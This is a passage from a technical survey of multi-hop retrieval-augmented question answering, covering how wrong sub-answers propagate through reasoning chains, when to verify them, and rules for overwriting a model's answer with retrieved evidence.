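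Knowing the real fact gives a model only limited protection against a false replacement. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues gave models short texts that contained one planted falsehood, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Some of the models used attention, the mechanism by which most current language models draw on earlier text. With 31-line texts, every attention-based model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood in at least 94.6% of cases. The rate was at least 93% even on facts that the models had answered correctly without the text. These models had no more than 3 billion parameters, and they were partly following instructions, because the prompt told them to answer only from the text. A model would be following instructions in the same way if a correction prompt told it to rely on the replacement.

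A false replacement can also damage the next search. *BridgeRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses the passage from the first hop to rank candidate passages for the second, and reports that a wrong first passage can worsen the ranking. These mistakes accounted for 38% of the remaining gap between the system and a perfect retriever.

A verifier has to be judged on the correct answers it replaces with wrong ones as well as the errors it fixes. If it changes a correct "Ireland" to "France", the later steps will probably use "France" just as they would have used a true correction.

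### When a model recovers by itself

Models don't always follow a wrong step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains from Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

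The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. Changed numbers rarely led to a wrong answer on GSM8K, but did in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The global facts figure is the most relevant to retrieval systems, because a model can redo a sum from the question but often can't work out a fact it never learned.

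Some of these wrong answers may have been unrelated to the inserted error, since a model is more likely to make mistakes on a hard question anyway. Human readers checked a sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases that an automatic rule had labeled as propagation and judged that the model had ignored the changed step in 40% of them, so the propagation rate for that benchmark may be too high. Still, continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted wording than those in which the model ignored the change, which suggests that the errors often did carry through.

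Models trained to reason at length before answering tend to recover more often. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on math, science and logic problems that all of them had solved. The researchers inserted text at five points in each chain of thought, such as a false mathematical fact, a faulty step or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, and sampled eight continuations. Most models reached the right answer in most continuations for nearly every problem. The smallest model did worst, and insertions near the start did more harm than later ones.

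Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the conditions in the problem. Sentences expressing doubt became more common right after an insertion and fell back to their usual level within about five sentences. Because of the extra checking, a false fact lengthened the rest of the reasoning by 11–22% for seven of the nine models, by 66% for the smallest, and by almost 400% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

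Paraphrasing a correct reasoning chain lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false statements did. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, it removed many of the hedges and self-checks. The original model then continued in the paraphrase's confident style and often stopped early. This is a reason to replace only the wrong sub-answer and leave the surrounding text unchanged.

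Von Recum and colleagues conclude that recovery from a disrupted chain depends mainly on the ability of the model that continues it. When QwQ-32B took over disrupted chains from the 1.5B model, most of its continuations reached the correct answer for 97% of the problems. When the 1.5B model took over disrupted chains from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67%, about the same as on its own disrupted chains.

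### Inserted errors are easier than a model's own

Experiments with inserted errors probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use, because researchers usually insert mistakes into problems that the model can solve, whereas the model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems that are hard for it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, the R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it more often, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500, a harder set.

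The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that wrong reasoning led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems, but the models reasoned correctly through most of those problems. When the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the recovery rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and benchmark, which is still far below the 55–78% for inserted slips.

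*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on inserted errors learned to fix those errors but not their own, even on toy tasks.

Telling a model where it went wrong isn't enough either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, and found that they solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the mistake was. Inserting a statement of low confidence did steer them away from wrong reasoning paths. A verifier that only flags a sub-answer as doubtful may therefore help, but the model may also need the right answer on questions of fact.

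### False statements in the prompt

*PHRBench* (2026) tests what models do with a false statement already in their context, as happens when one part of a system passes its output to another. It has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question comes with one true piece of background and several false versions, each differing from the true one by a single targeted change. Comparing results from the true and false versions gives an estimate of how much a system would gain by correcting one statement in the context.

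The false background lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across 18 models. GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.5% to 46.4%. Newer models have since replaced both. Of the benchmark's three types of false background, false reports of a problem's conditions did the most harm, and they are also the closest to a wrong sub-answer. Models kept about 98% of their accuracy when the background was an outdated scientific theory.

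According to the study, stronger models are more vulnerable, but this is partly because they have more correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5 lost 4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 8.0 points at 72 billion, about 16% of its accuracy with true background in both cases. In other families, the proportion rose with model size. Llama 3.1, for example, lost 7% of its accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 15% at 70 billion.

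The benchmark also classifies whether a model accepted the false statement, worked around it or openly corrected it, regardless of its final answer. GPT-5.2 accepted it in 41% of responses, worked around it in 55% and corrected it in 4%. The largest Qwen3 model corrected it most often, in 39% of responses, but both corrected it and reached the right answer in only 25%, so over a third of its corrections ended in a wrong answer. Some of these questions may have been too hard for the model anyway, like the Omanic questions that models got wrong even though every earlier answer was right.

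### Whether larger models snowball more

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used web search to check the claims in long factual answers from three families of open models, run with reasoning mode off. On a set of open-ended factual prompts, Qwen3-0.6B made false claims 63% of the time at the start of an answer, compared with 11% for Qwen3-32B. But by the end of an answer, the error rate had risen by 14% in relative terms for the smaller model and 153% for the larger one.

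Larger models are still far more accurate than smaller ones in absolute terms. Chakrabarti's reported figures imply that about 28% of the 32B model's claims were false at the end of an answer, compared with about 72% for the 0.6B model. The paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable, and they are in the sense that their accuracy falls off more steeply.

The same applies to the effect of one false claim on the next. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and for the 8B model 1.71 times. The underlying probabilities put this in perspective:

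| Model | Next claim false after a true claim | Next claim false after a false claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | about 80% | about 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | about 50% | about 21 points |

The larger model is less likely to make a false claim whether or not it has already made one, but an earlier false claim makes more difference to it. If the whole difference were an effect of the earlier claim, correcting that claim would help the larger model more, but some of the difference probably reflects how obscure the subject is. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by also looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims. The effect remained, though some parts of an answer may still be harder than others.

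A further experiment left the false claim in place and changed how the model chose its next words. It made the model less likely to pick words for which its predictions differed unusually from a stronger model's. This cut later false claims by 35–74% across six models. A false claim can therefore stay in the text without making all later false claims inevitable. This is consistent with Sadi and colleagues' finding that the number of later errors depended little on whether the replacement was true.

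## Splitting the question and choosing which answers to check

Before a system can replace a wrong sub-answer, it has to find the sub-answer in the model's text. The difficulty depends on whether the model answers in separate rounds, writes a few sentences or thousands of words of reasoning, or states each fact as a database entry. The format also limits which errors a check can find.

### What to check

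Sub-answers are easiest to check when the model works in separate rounds. In each round it writes one sub-question and one sub-answer, as in *Knowledge-Driven CoT*, and a program can extract both. On the *Candida* question, the second round would contain "What is Shaw's country of citizenship?" and "United Kingdom". Separate rounds require at least one model call per hop, and checking the sub-answers doesn't catch a badly chosen sub-question or a false inference from correct sub-answers.

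In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes all its steps in one call, and the natural unit to check is the sentence. A sentence can contain several facts or none, and it doesn't include the question it answers, so the system has to write that question. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chain that wrongly names John Kennedy as the US president born on 4 August 1961. A search for Kennedy's birthday would return pages about the wrong man, but asking which president was born on that date can lead to the right one. To get the second question, the system shows the model the original question along with the sentence.

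If the model doesn't see corrections to earlier sentences, its later questions may repeat the original error. For example, if the next sentence names Kennedy's wife, the system may still ask about Kennedy after it has corrected the president. Working in rounds avoids this problem if the model writes each sub-question only after the previous answer is settled. Splitting sentences into single claims, as SAFE does with its atomic steps, makes each check more precise but requires more checks.

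Sentences are too small a unit for models trained to reason at length. According to *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), such models write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens per question, and a sentence averages 23 tokens, so even a 12,000-token trace has about 500 sentences. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained a small classifier to split traces where the model finishes an inference or changes strategy. These units average 127 tokens, so the same trace would have about 94 of them. CheckRLM also uses a larger unit, checking reasoning a paragraph at a time.

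The classifier's boundaries closely matched those of a human annotator on three multi-hop benchmarks, but the test used only 15 traces from each. Those traces had eight or nine units (roughly 1,000 tokens), so the result may not hold for much longer ones. A paragraph can also include a guess that the model later withdraws, or one false fact among several true ones. The checker then has to find the claim that the model relies on.

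The smallest unit is a single relation from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Shaw, citizenship, Ireland). Checking one can be as simple as looking it up, but the database may not contain the fact, a triple can't hold conditions such as dates, and the committee count still needs a calculator. A lookup can also return many candidates, and a model then has to choose among them. *ProgRAG* (2025) tests a system that does this and reports that the model's uncertainty rose with the number of candidates before leveling off, and was generally higher when the model had dropped the triple containing the right answer. The system made 42% fewer model calls than PoG, another knowledge-graph system, so the number of calls needed to check relations depends heavily on how the search works.

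A checker should compare evidence with the sub-question, because the passage that answers a later hop is often about a bridge entity that the full question doesn't name. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested a small, 184-million-parameter model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. It reported the model's AUC, which is the chance that a needed passage scores higher than a distractor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the model judged passages against the whole question, its AUC was 0.95 on single-hop questions but only 0.52–0.64 on three multi-hop benchmarks. For later hops in MuSiQue, replacing the whole question with the benchmark's own sub-question raised AUC from 0.55 to 0.84. A modern language model might do better with the whole question than this small checker, but it would still lack the bridge entity's name.

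### Planning ahead or asking one question at a time

Self-Ask, a 2022 prompting method, was an early form of the round format. The model asks itself follow-up questions and answers them before returning to the main question. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the method relied on the model's own memory for those answers. Self-Ask made the sub-answers easy to see but did not check them.

Later systems differ in when they write the sub-questions. ORACLE, which Bian, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Query to Logic*, plans them all in advance. A model lists the kinds of things in the question and how they relate, turns the list into a logical formula, and derives the sub-questions from that. Where a sub-question needs an earlier answer, the plan has a placeholder that the system fills in before searching, as in "What is [answer 1]'s country of citizenship?" A full plan shows which steps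 are independent, so a builder could run the *Candida* author search and the committee count at the same time. However, if the plan omits a step, the system does not add it later.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, ORACLE's plans for 2WikiMultiHopQA questions had the same number of steps as the benchmark's evidence in 46% of cases, one extra in 39%, and one too few in 12%. The final answers scored 48 on F1 when the numbers matched, 69 with an extra step, and 41 with one too few. F1 measures word overlap with the gold answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Bian and colleagues conclude that an extra step is often helpful and a missing one harmful. But the three groups contain different questions. A question that compares two people's birth dates has two facts in its evidence and may need a third step to compare them, so some of the "extra" steps were probably necessary.

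The alternative is to write each sub-question after seeing the previous answer. This lets the model adapt to what it finds, and Kumar's results suggest that evidence also helps it write better sub-questions. When Qwen2.5-7B split MuSiQue questions without retrieving anything, the checker's AUC on later hops was 0.53, slightly worse than with the original question. AUC rose to 0.64 when the model first read the top retrieved passage, still well below the 0.84 reached with the benchmark's own sub-questions. Bad splitting can therefore make a check less accurate before the checker sees any evidence.

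In *Credible Plan-Driven RAG Method for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a system that writes sub-questions one at a time can follow a wrong line of reasoning because it doesn't take the whole problem into account. Their system, PAR RAG, plans all the steps first, then checks each answer and uses it to reword the next sub-question.

### Sub-questions that lose the name

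A sound plan can still fail if its sub-questions are too vague to search with. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the hometown of the author of a novel about a male roe deer. The system correctly identified the author as Felix Salten, then searched for "the home city of this author". It retrieved a passage about J.K. Rowling and answered Yate, her birthplace, instead of Vienna.

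Their system, ChainRAG, looks for pronouns and words such as "this" in each sub-question. If it finds one, a model rewrites the sub-question using the earlier sub-questions and answers, so the search is for the home city of Felix Salten. The table shows the percentage of needed passages that appeared in the top two results in tests with GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | First sub-question | Second, as first written | Second, after rewriting |
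|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 55.5 | 40.9 | 58.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.5 | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| HotpotQA | 54.7 | 49.2 | 61.8 |

The last two columns matter most because they compare two wordings of the same sub-question. Rewriting recovered most or all of the loss on every benchmark. Without rewriting, ChainRAG's final scores on MuSiQue fell by about 30%. The full system scored 50.5 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 37.5 for simple retrieval with sub-questions and 46.5 for the best competing system. But on HotpotQA its better version was level with the competing system LongRAG, and on MuSiQue with GLM-4-Plus another system scored slightly higher.

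Zhu and colleagues reviewed 600 questions by hand and found that Qwen2.5-72B had split 89% of them reasonably but restored missing names correctly only 79% of the time. A trigger based on pronouns may also miss vague descriptions such as "the performer", which caused LogicRAG to fail in the earlier example.

Putting names into queries can misdirect the search if a name is wrong. In a four-hop case from *HyperProve* (2026), the system chose Francis J. Banfield instead of Samuel Brannan at the second hop, put that name into its next query, and ended up with New Jersey instead of Rio Linda. It is therefore best to check each sub-answer before its name goes into the next query.

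### Checking only when the model is unsure

Checking every sub-answer is the simplest policy. The alternative is to check only those the model seems unsure of. Verify-and-Edit, which Zhao and colleagues built around GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), estimates uncertainty by sampling:

1. The model writes five chains for the same question.
2. If at least three reach the same final answer, the system keeps that answer and checks nothing.
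3. Otherwise, it takes the chain with the most common answer and writes a verifying question for each sentence.
4. It searches for each question, has the model answer from the results, and replaces the sentence with that answer.
5. The model reads the edited chain and gives a new final answer.

The majority rule is a slight simplification, because the system weights answers by their probability. With Google search, the system raised accuracy from 31.2% to 37.7% on a difficult subset of HotpotQA and from 27.7% to 33.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On Fever, a benchmark for checking factual claims that needs less multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.9%. When the system could instead choose from a few paragraphs that included the needed ones, it reached 56.8% on HotpotQA, so finding the evidence was a major limit. Two volunteers compared 50 pairs of chains and judged the edited one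 more factual 53% of the time and the original 17%, although they agreed only moderately. The model tested is long obsolete, but the design is still a useful reference.

Agreement on the final answer only indirectly measures whether the sub-answers are right. All five chains could contain the error that Yeats wrote *Candida* and still reach the same final answer, Fine Gael. To find the error, the system would have to compare answers to each sub-question, which requires matching the steps across chains or sampling every step separately.

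*Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (Ko, Seo and Kim, 2025) presents CoopRAG, which asks the model to write its chain as triples and leave a marked blank wherever it lacks confidence, rather than using sampling. For *Candida*, the chain might begin with (*Candida*, author, Bernard Shaw) and (Bernard Shaw, citizenship, *uncertain*). The system adds this partial chain and its sub-questions to the search query, retrieves documents, and has the model fill the blanks from them. CoopRAG thus tries to keep guesses out of the query, whereas Verify-and-Edit corrects them after the model has made them.

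With GPT-4o-mini, CoopRAG answered 52.3% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, compared with 47.2% for a version without the blanks. The gains on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA were similar. But the version without blanks also skipped the step in which the model completes the chain from the documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving blanks and how much came from filling them.

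Other systems check for uncertainty while the model is writing. FLARE and DRAGIN, both summarized in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), search when the model gives a low probability to the words it produces. Guo and colleagues note that some commercial models don't expose the probabilities or internal states these methods need.

Their own system combines three other signals: the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether three alternative continuations agree. On MuSiQue, it averaged 1.8 searches per question and scored 71.2 F1. IRCoT, which searches at fixed intervals, averaged 3.4 searches and scored 65.4. The tests covered models from the DeepSeek-R1 and o1 generation. The searches added evidence for later reasoning but did not overwrite sub-answers, so the result supports selective searching more directly than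 selective correction.

### Errors the model is sure of

All these methods assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that break this assumption. They sampled 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's standard answer, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improve, sampling may miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

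Tan and colleagues also tested how well common methods separate errors from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A method based on disagreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. Most of the results on self-consistent errors were worse than guessing, because the models repeated their false answers at least as often as their true ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better, at 0.53–0.75.

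The questions in these tests stood alone, so the rates may differ for sub-answers within a chain, but the mechanism would be the same. If a model always answers that Shaw was a citizen of the United Kingdom, Verify-and-Edit finds that its samples agree and CoopRAG leaves no blank. Verify-and-Edit's majority rule also passes errors that only three or four of its five samples share, so it can miss errors beyond the fully consistent ones that Tan and colleagues counted.

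A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even to a question it reliably answers correctly under other prompts. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then changed the prompt in ordinary ways until it got some of them wrong. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty. The width of that range suggests that builders should measure the rate on the model they use.

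The labels used to train an uncertainty detector can miss the same kind of mistake. For models that can't report confidence partway through, Guo and colleagues trained a substitute detector on labels that mark a step as wrong if the next step revises, contradicts or doubts it. A mistake that goes unchallenged in the next step is therefore labeled correct.

A different model can provide a better signal. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Their detector, which uses the internal states of both models, outperformed the one-model version on every set of self-consistent errors they tested. A builder without access to internal states could have a second model answer each sub-question and send any disagreement to the retriever. This adds one short call per step, and the two models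 can still give the same wrong answer.

### The cost of checking a four-step chain

Suppose writing a four-step chain takes one model call. Checking each step takes one search and two short calls, one to write the verifying question and one to answer it from the search results. After the checks, one more call produces the final answer. The selective system samples five chains and checks only when agreement among them is low, which happened for 40% of questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

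| Average per question | Check every chain | Check only when agreement is low |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to write chains | 1 | 5 |
| Calls to check and answer again | 9 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Total model calls | 10 | 8.6 |
| Searches | 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |

Selective checking saves 60% of the searches but only 14% of the model calls. It may even use more tokens, since writing a chain usually takes more text than writing a verifying question. If a chain costs c, checking it in full costs k, the system samples n chains, and it checks a share f of them, then selective checking is cheaper only when

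(1 − f) × k > (n − 1) × c

Using five samples to choose which 40% of the answers to check saves tokens only if checking every answer would take at least 6.7 times as many tokens as writing the chain. For a reasoning model that writes 12,000 tokens, that is 80,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' PAR RAG, which checks every step, used about 10,000 tokens and 27 seconds per multi-hop question with Qwen-Plus, including planning and answering, while plain retrieval used about 800 tokens and 3.4 seconds. If a system can pull four sub-answers out of a long trace, checking all of them probably takes far fewer tokens than sampling the whole trace five times. Signals that need less computation than repeated sampling lower the threshold, and Guo and colleagues put the overhead of theirs at 8% of the reasoning.

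Selective checking can still be more accurate than full checking, because a verifier sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose 1,000 four-step chains contain 4,000 sub-answers, 400 of them wrong. A selective system that measures agreement at each step flags 1,600 sub-answers, including 280 of the wrong ones, and the verifier fixes 80% of the errors it checks. Full checking then fixes 320 errors and selective checking fixes 224. But full checking also runs the verifier on 3,600 correct sub-answers, compared with 1,320 for selective checking.

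In this made-up but plausible example, if the verifier turns 2% of the correct sub-answers it checks into wrong ones, full checking gives a net gain of 248 correct sub-answers, compared with 198 for selective checking. At 6%, full checking gains only 104, compared with 145 for selective checking. The two policies break even at about 4%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the agreement threshold on HotpotQA. Accuracy peaked near a simple majority and fell when the system also edited chains with higher agreement, most of which were already correct.

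## Finding a verified answer and deciding whether to overwrite

To check a sub-answer, a system needs a second answer from outside the model and a rule for choosing between the two. Either answer can be wrong, so the system will replace correct answers with wrong ones if the rule favors the outside source too heavily, and keep the model's errors if it favors the model too heavily.

### KD-CoT, an early complete system

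*Knowledge-Driven CoT* (KD-CoT, 2023) used models that are long obsolete. It is still worth studying because Wang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, which helps show where its gains came from.

In each round, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) writes a sub-question and a sub-answer, and three smaller models then check them:

- The retriever, built on the 110-million-parameter model BERT, fetches 100 passages. It searches Wikipedia and Freebase together, after a program has turned the Freebase facts about each entity into a passage of text.
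- The reader, T5-large, processes each passage alongside the sub-question and writes one candidate answer based on all of them.
- The verifier, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, receives the sub-question, ChatGPT's answer and the reader's answer. It returns the one it prefers or writes a third.

In one example, the verifier had to choose between "Maldives" and "South African" as the Mediterranean country that contains Zonguldak Province. It output "Turkey" instead, which is correct. Its input contains only the question and the two answers, with no passage, so it relies on what it learned in training, including fine-tuning on the benchmarks' training questions.

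The external system changed about half of the sub-answers in each round, but never the final answer.

The tests used ComplexWebQuestions and WebQSP, a set of mostly single-hop questions about facts in Freebase. The table gives Hit@1, the percentage of questions answered correctly. ChatGPT's output counted as correct if it contained a gold answer, which is a lenient test because naming several candidates can raise the score.

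| System | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in rounds, no correction | 60.6 | 50.6 |
| Full KD-CoT | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| KD-CoT without the verifier | 59.9 | 49.2 |
| KD-CoT without the retriever and reader | 66.8 | 49.2 |
| Retriever and reader alone | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Verifier's base model, fine-tuned to answer directly | 63.8 | 48.4 |

Correction in KD-CoT added 8.0 points on WebQSP and 5.1 on ComplexWebQuestions. It changed wrong answers to right ones in 13.5% of cases on WebQSP and right answers to wrong ones in 5.8%. On ComplexWebQuestions, the rates were 10.6% and 5.4%. These appear to be percentages of all questions, since the differences nearly match the overall gains. If so, KD-CoT fixed about a third of ChatGPT's wrong answers on WebQSP and a fifth on ComplexWebQuestions, but replaced about a tenth of ChatGPT's right answers with wrong ones on both.

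Without the verifier, the reader's answer presumably replaced ChatGPT's every time, and scores fell slightly below those with no correction. Retrieval therefore helped only when the verifier decided whether to use the reader's answer.

Removing the retriever and reader instead left the WebQSP score at 66.8, preserving 6.2 of the 8.0 points gained, so most of the improvement on that benchmark came from the trained verifier. This may be because the verifier's base model, with similar fine-tuning and no retrieval, could answer more WebQSP questions than ChatGPT (last row of the table). On ComplexWebQuestions, the verifier without retrieval scored below the uncorrected baseline, so the gain there needed both the verifier and retrieval.

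On WebQSP, KD-CoT's retriever and reader did better without ChatGPT than the full system did with it. The full system outperformed both ChatGPT alone and the retriever and reader alone only on the harder questions.

The reader's own benchmark score also may not show how well it answers sub-questions. The reader scored 73.7 on the original WebQSP questions, but the system scored only 59.9 when the reader supplied the sub-answers without a verifier. ChatGPT may have lost some correct answers in its unchecked final step. Another likely cause is the wording of the sub-questions. The reader had trained on full questions, but some of ChatGPT's sub-questions were strings of keywords, such as "cancer type in Eva Peron". Builders should measure a reader's accuracy on the sub-questions their own system writes.

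### When overwriting pays

A short calculation shows how good a verifier has to be. Suppose the model answers a sub-question correctly with probability p, the source (the retriever and reader together) does so with probability r, and the two are independent. There are three cases:

- Both are right, with probability pr. Either choice is then correct.
- Exactly one is right, with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p), which equals p + r − 2pr. The verifier picks the right one with probability v.
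- Both are wrong, and choosing between them can't help.

Adding the first two cases gives the accuracy after checking:

accuracy = pr + v(p + r − 2pr)

If the original answer is right with probability p = 0.70 and the replacement is independently right with probability r = 0.74, both are right 51.8% of the time, exactly one is right 40.4% of the time, and neither is right 7.8% of the time. If the system picks the right answer in 80% of the cases where exactly one is right (v = 0.8), its accuracy is 0.518 + 0.8 × 0.404, or about 0.84. Always overwriting would give an accuracy of 0.74, and never overwriting would give 0.70.

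Only the source is right in 22.2% of all cases, or 55% of the cases in which exactly one answer is right. Always overwriting makes the right choice in that 55%, so a verifier with v below about 0.55 is worse than always overwriting. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss gives 0.72, the average of p and r.

The break-even point rises quickly as the model improves and the source stays the same:

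| Model accuracy (p) | Source accuracy (r) | Best result without a verifier | Break-even v | Accuracy with v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74, always overwriting | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90, never overwriting | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95, never overwriting | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The same verifier that gained 10 points in the first row makes the system worse in the last row. The model alone is right in 24.7% of cases and the source alone in 3.7%, so there are almost seven correct answers the verifier could wrongly overwrite for every error it could fix. Even if it fixed every one of those errors, overwriting 15% of those correct answers would cancel the gain. Results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not hold for current models, which would have a much higher p on most benchmarks.

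A single value of v doesn't show this imbalance, so it is better to measure separately how often the verifier keeps the model's answer when only the model is right and how often it takes the source's answer when only the source is right. A verifier that can write a third answer, like KD-CoT's, can also correct some cases where both are wrong. In the first row of the table, that could add at most 7.8 points.

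The source's accuracy and the verifier's skill also need to be measured separately because problems with each require different fixes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) studied systems that check claims against retrieved evidence. When the model judging the claim had received the complete evidence, the remaining errors came from how it read that evidence or from the system's later checks on its verdict, so a larger document collection would not have fixed them.

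### When the model and the source fail together

Model and source are rarely independent. Some facts are obscure for both, and often the same language model answers from memory and also reads the passages. If c is the probability that both are right, the formula becomes:

accuracy = c + v(p + r − 2c)

A verifier can help only when exactly one answer is right. With p and r fixed, these cases become rarer as c increases. A perfect verifier could reach at most p + r − c.

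*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to estimate these quantities. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and ComplexWebQuestions, first from memory and then with 20 retrieved passages. Its answer exactly matched the gold answer on 29.3% of questions from memory and 28.75% with passages. Choosing the correct answer whenever either was correct would have scored 40.35%, so both answers were right on 17.7% of questions. If the two had been independent, both would have been right on 8.4%, and perfect choosing would have scored 49.6%.

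The study's rule for choosing raised accuracy to 34.4%, which implies a v of about 0.74. The study used answers to whole questions, so the figure may differ for sub-answers.

The rule uses no trained verifier. It computes a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

M = M_prior + 0.5 × M_bind

M_prior compares how likely each answer is under the model given only the question. It is negative if the model's own answer is more likely. M_bind measures how much more likely each answer becomes when the question is added to the passages. This discounts a name that is likely only because the passages mention it often. The system takes the retrieved answer if M is above −1.5. If M_bind is zero, the system can take the retrieved answer even when it is up to about 4.5 times less likely per token than the model's own.

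The first term protects correct answers, and removing it lowered the 8B model's F1 by 3.6 points. But it also protects wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability. If a model assigns high probability to Shaw having been a citizen of the United Kingdom, M_prior counts strongly against "Ireland", and the evidence has to outweigh it. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, as FLARE and DRAGIN do.

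A verifier can be prone to the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The verifiers accepted errors from their own model more often than errors from other models, after the analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency. *VeriCite* (2025) reports a related result for text. In a test on 200 questions, answers and citations were worse when Llama-3-8B both wrote the answers and checked them against passages than when a separate model, trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement, did the checking.

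Showing a model a passage also changes its answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work in which models followed fluent passages 96% of the time when the passages contradicted their own knowledge. It also cites other work in which even an irrelevant passage made models disregard an answer they knew in more than 60% of cases. A system that needs an independent answer from the model should therefore record it before showing the model any evidence, as all the systems described here do.

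### Other rules for overwriting

Several other systems avoid a trained verifier by setting a condition that the source has to meet before it can overwrite the model.

*Generate-then-Ground in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes GenGround, which also used gpt-3.5-turbo and requires the model to cite a passage to confirm or revise its answer. The model first answers a sub-question from memory, and the retriever finds ten documents. The model then reads the documents three at a time, stopping when it finds a passage to cite. If it finds none, it keeps its original answer.

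The model's F1 on HotpotQA was 52.3 when it read documents in small batches and 47.3 when it read all ten at once. But with small batches, a misleading passage in the first batch can end the search before the model reaches the right one.

Three annotators audited 100 HotpotQA cases. The model was right immediately in 28.7%, was wrong but corrected itself in 24.5%, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 5.6%. It therefore started with a right answer in only about 34% of cases (28.7% plus 5.6%) and replaced roughly one in six of those answers with a wrong one, although Shi and colleagues call the 5.6% figure low. It corrected about 37% of its wrong answers. This rule helps more than it hurts when p is low, as it was here. If p had been 0.90 and the two rates had stayed the same, the model would have corrected a wrong answer in 3.7% of cases and replaced a right one in 14.7%.

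*Search-in-the-Chain* (Xu, Pang et al., 2023) uses a reader's confidence to decide whether to overwrite an answer. First, gpt-3.5-turbo writes a whole chain of sub-questions and answers, marking any sub-question it can't answer. For each sub-question, the system retrieves a single document, and the reader extracts an answer and gives it a confidence score. The system intervenes if the reader's answer doesn't appear in the model's answer and the score is above 1.5. If the model left the sub-question unanswered, the system passes on the reader's answer whatever the score, since there is no answer to overwrite.

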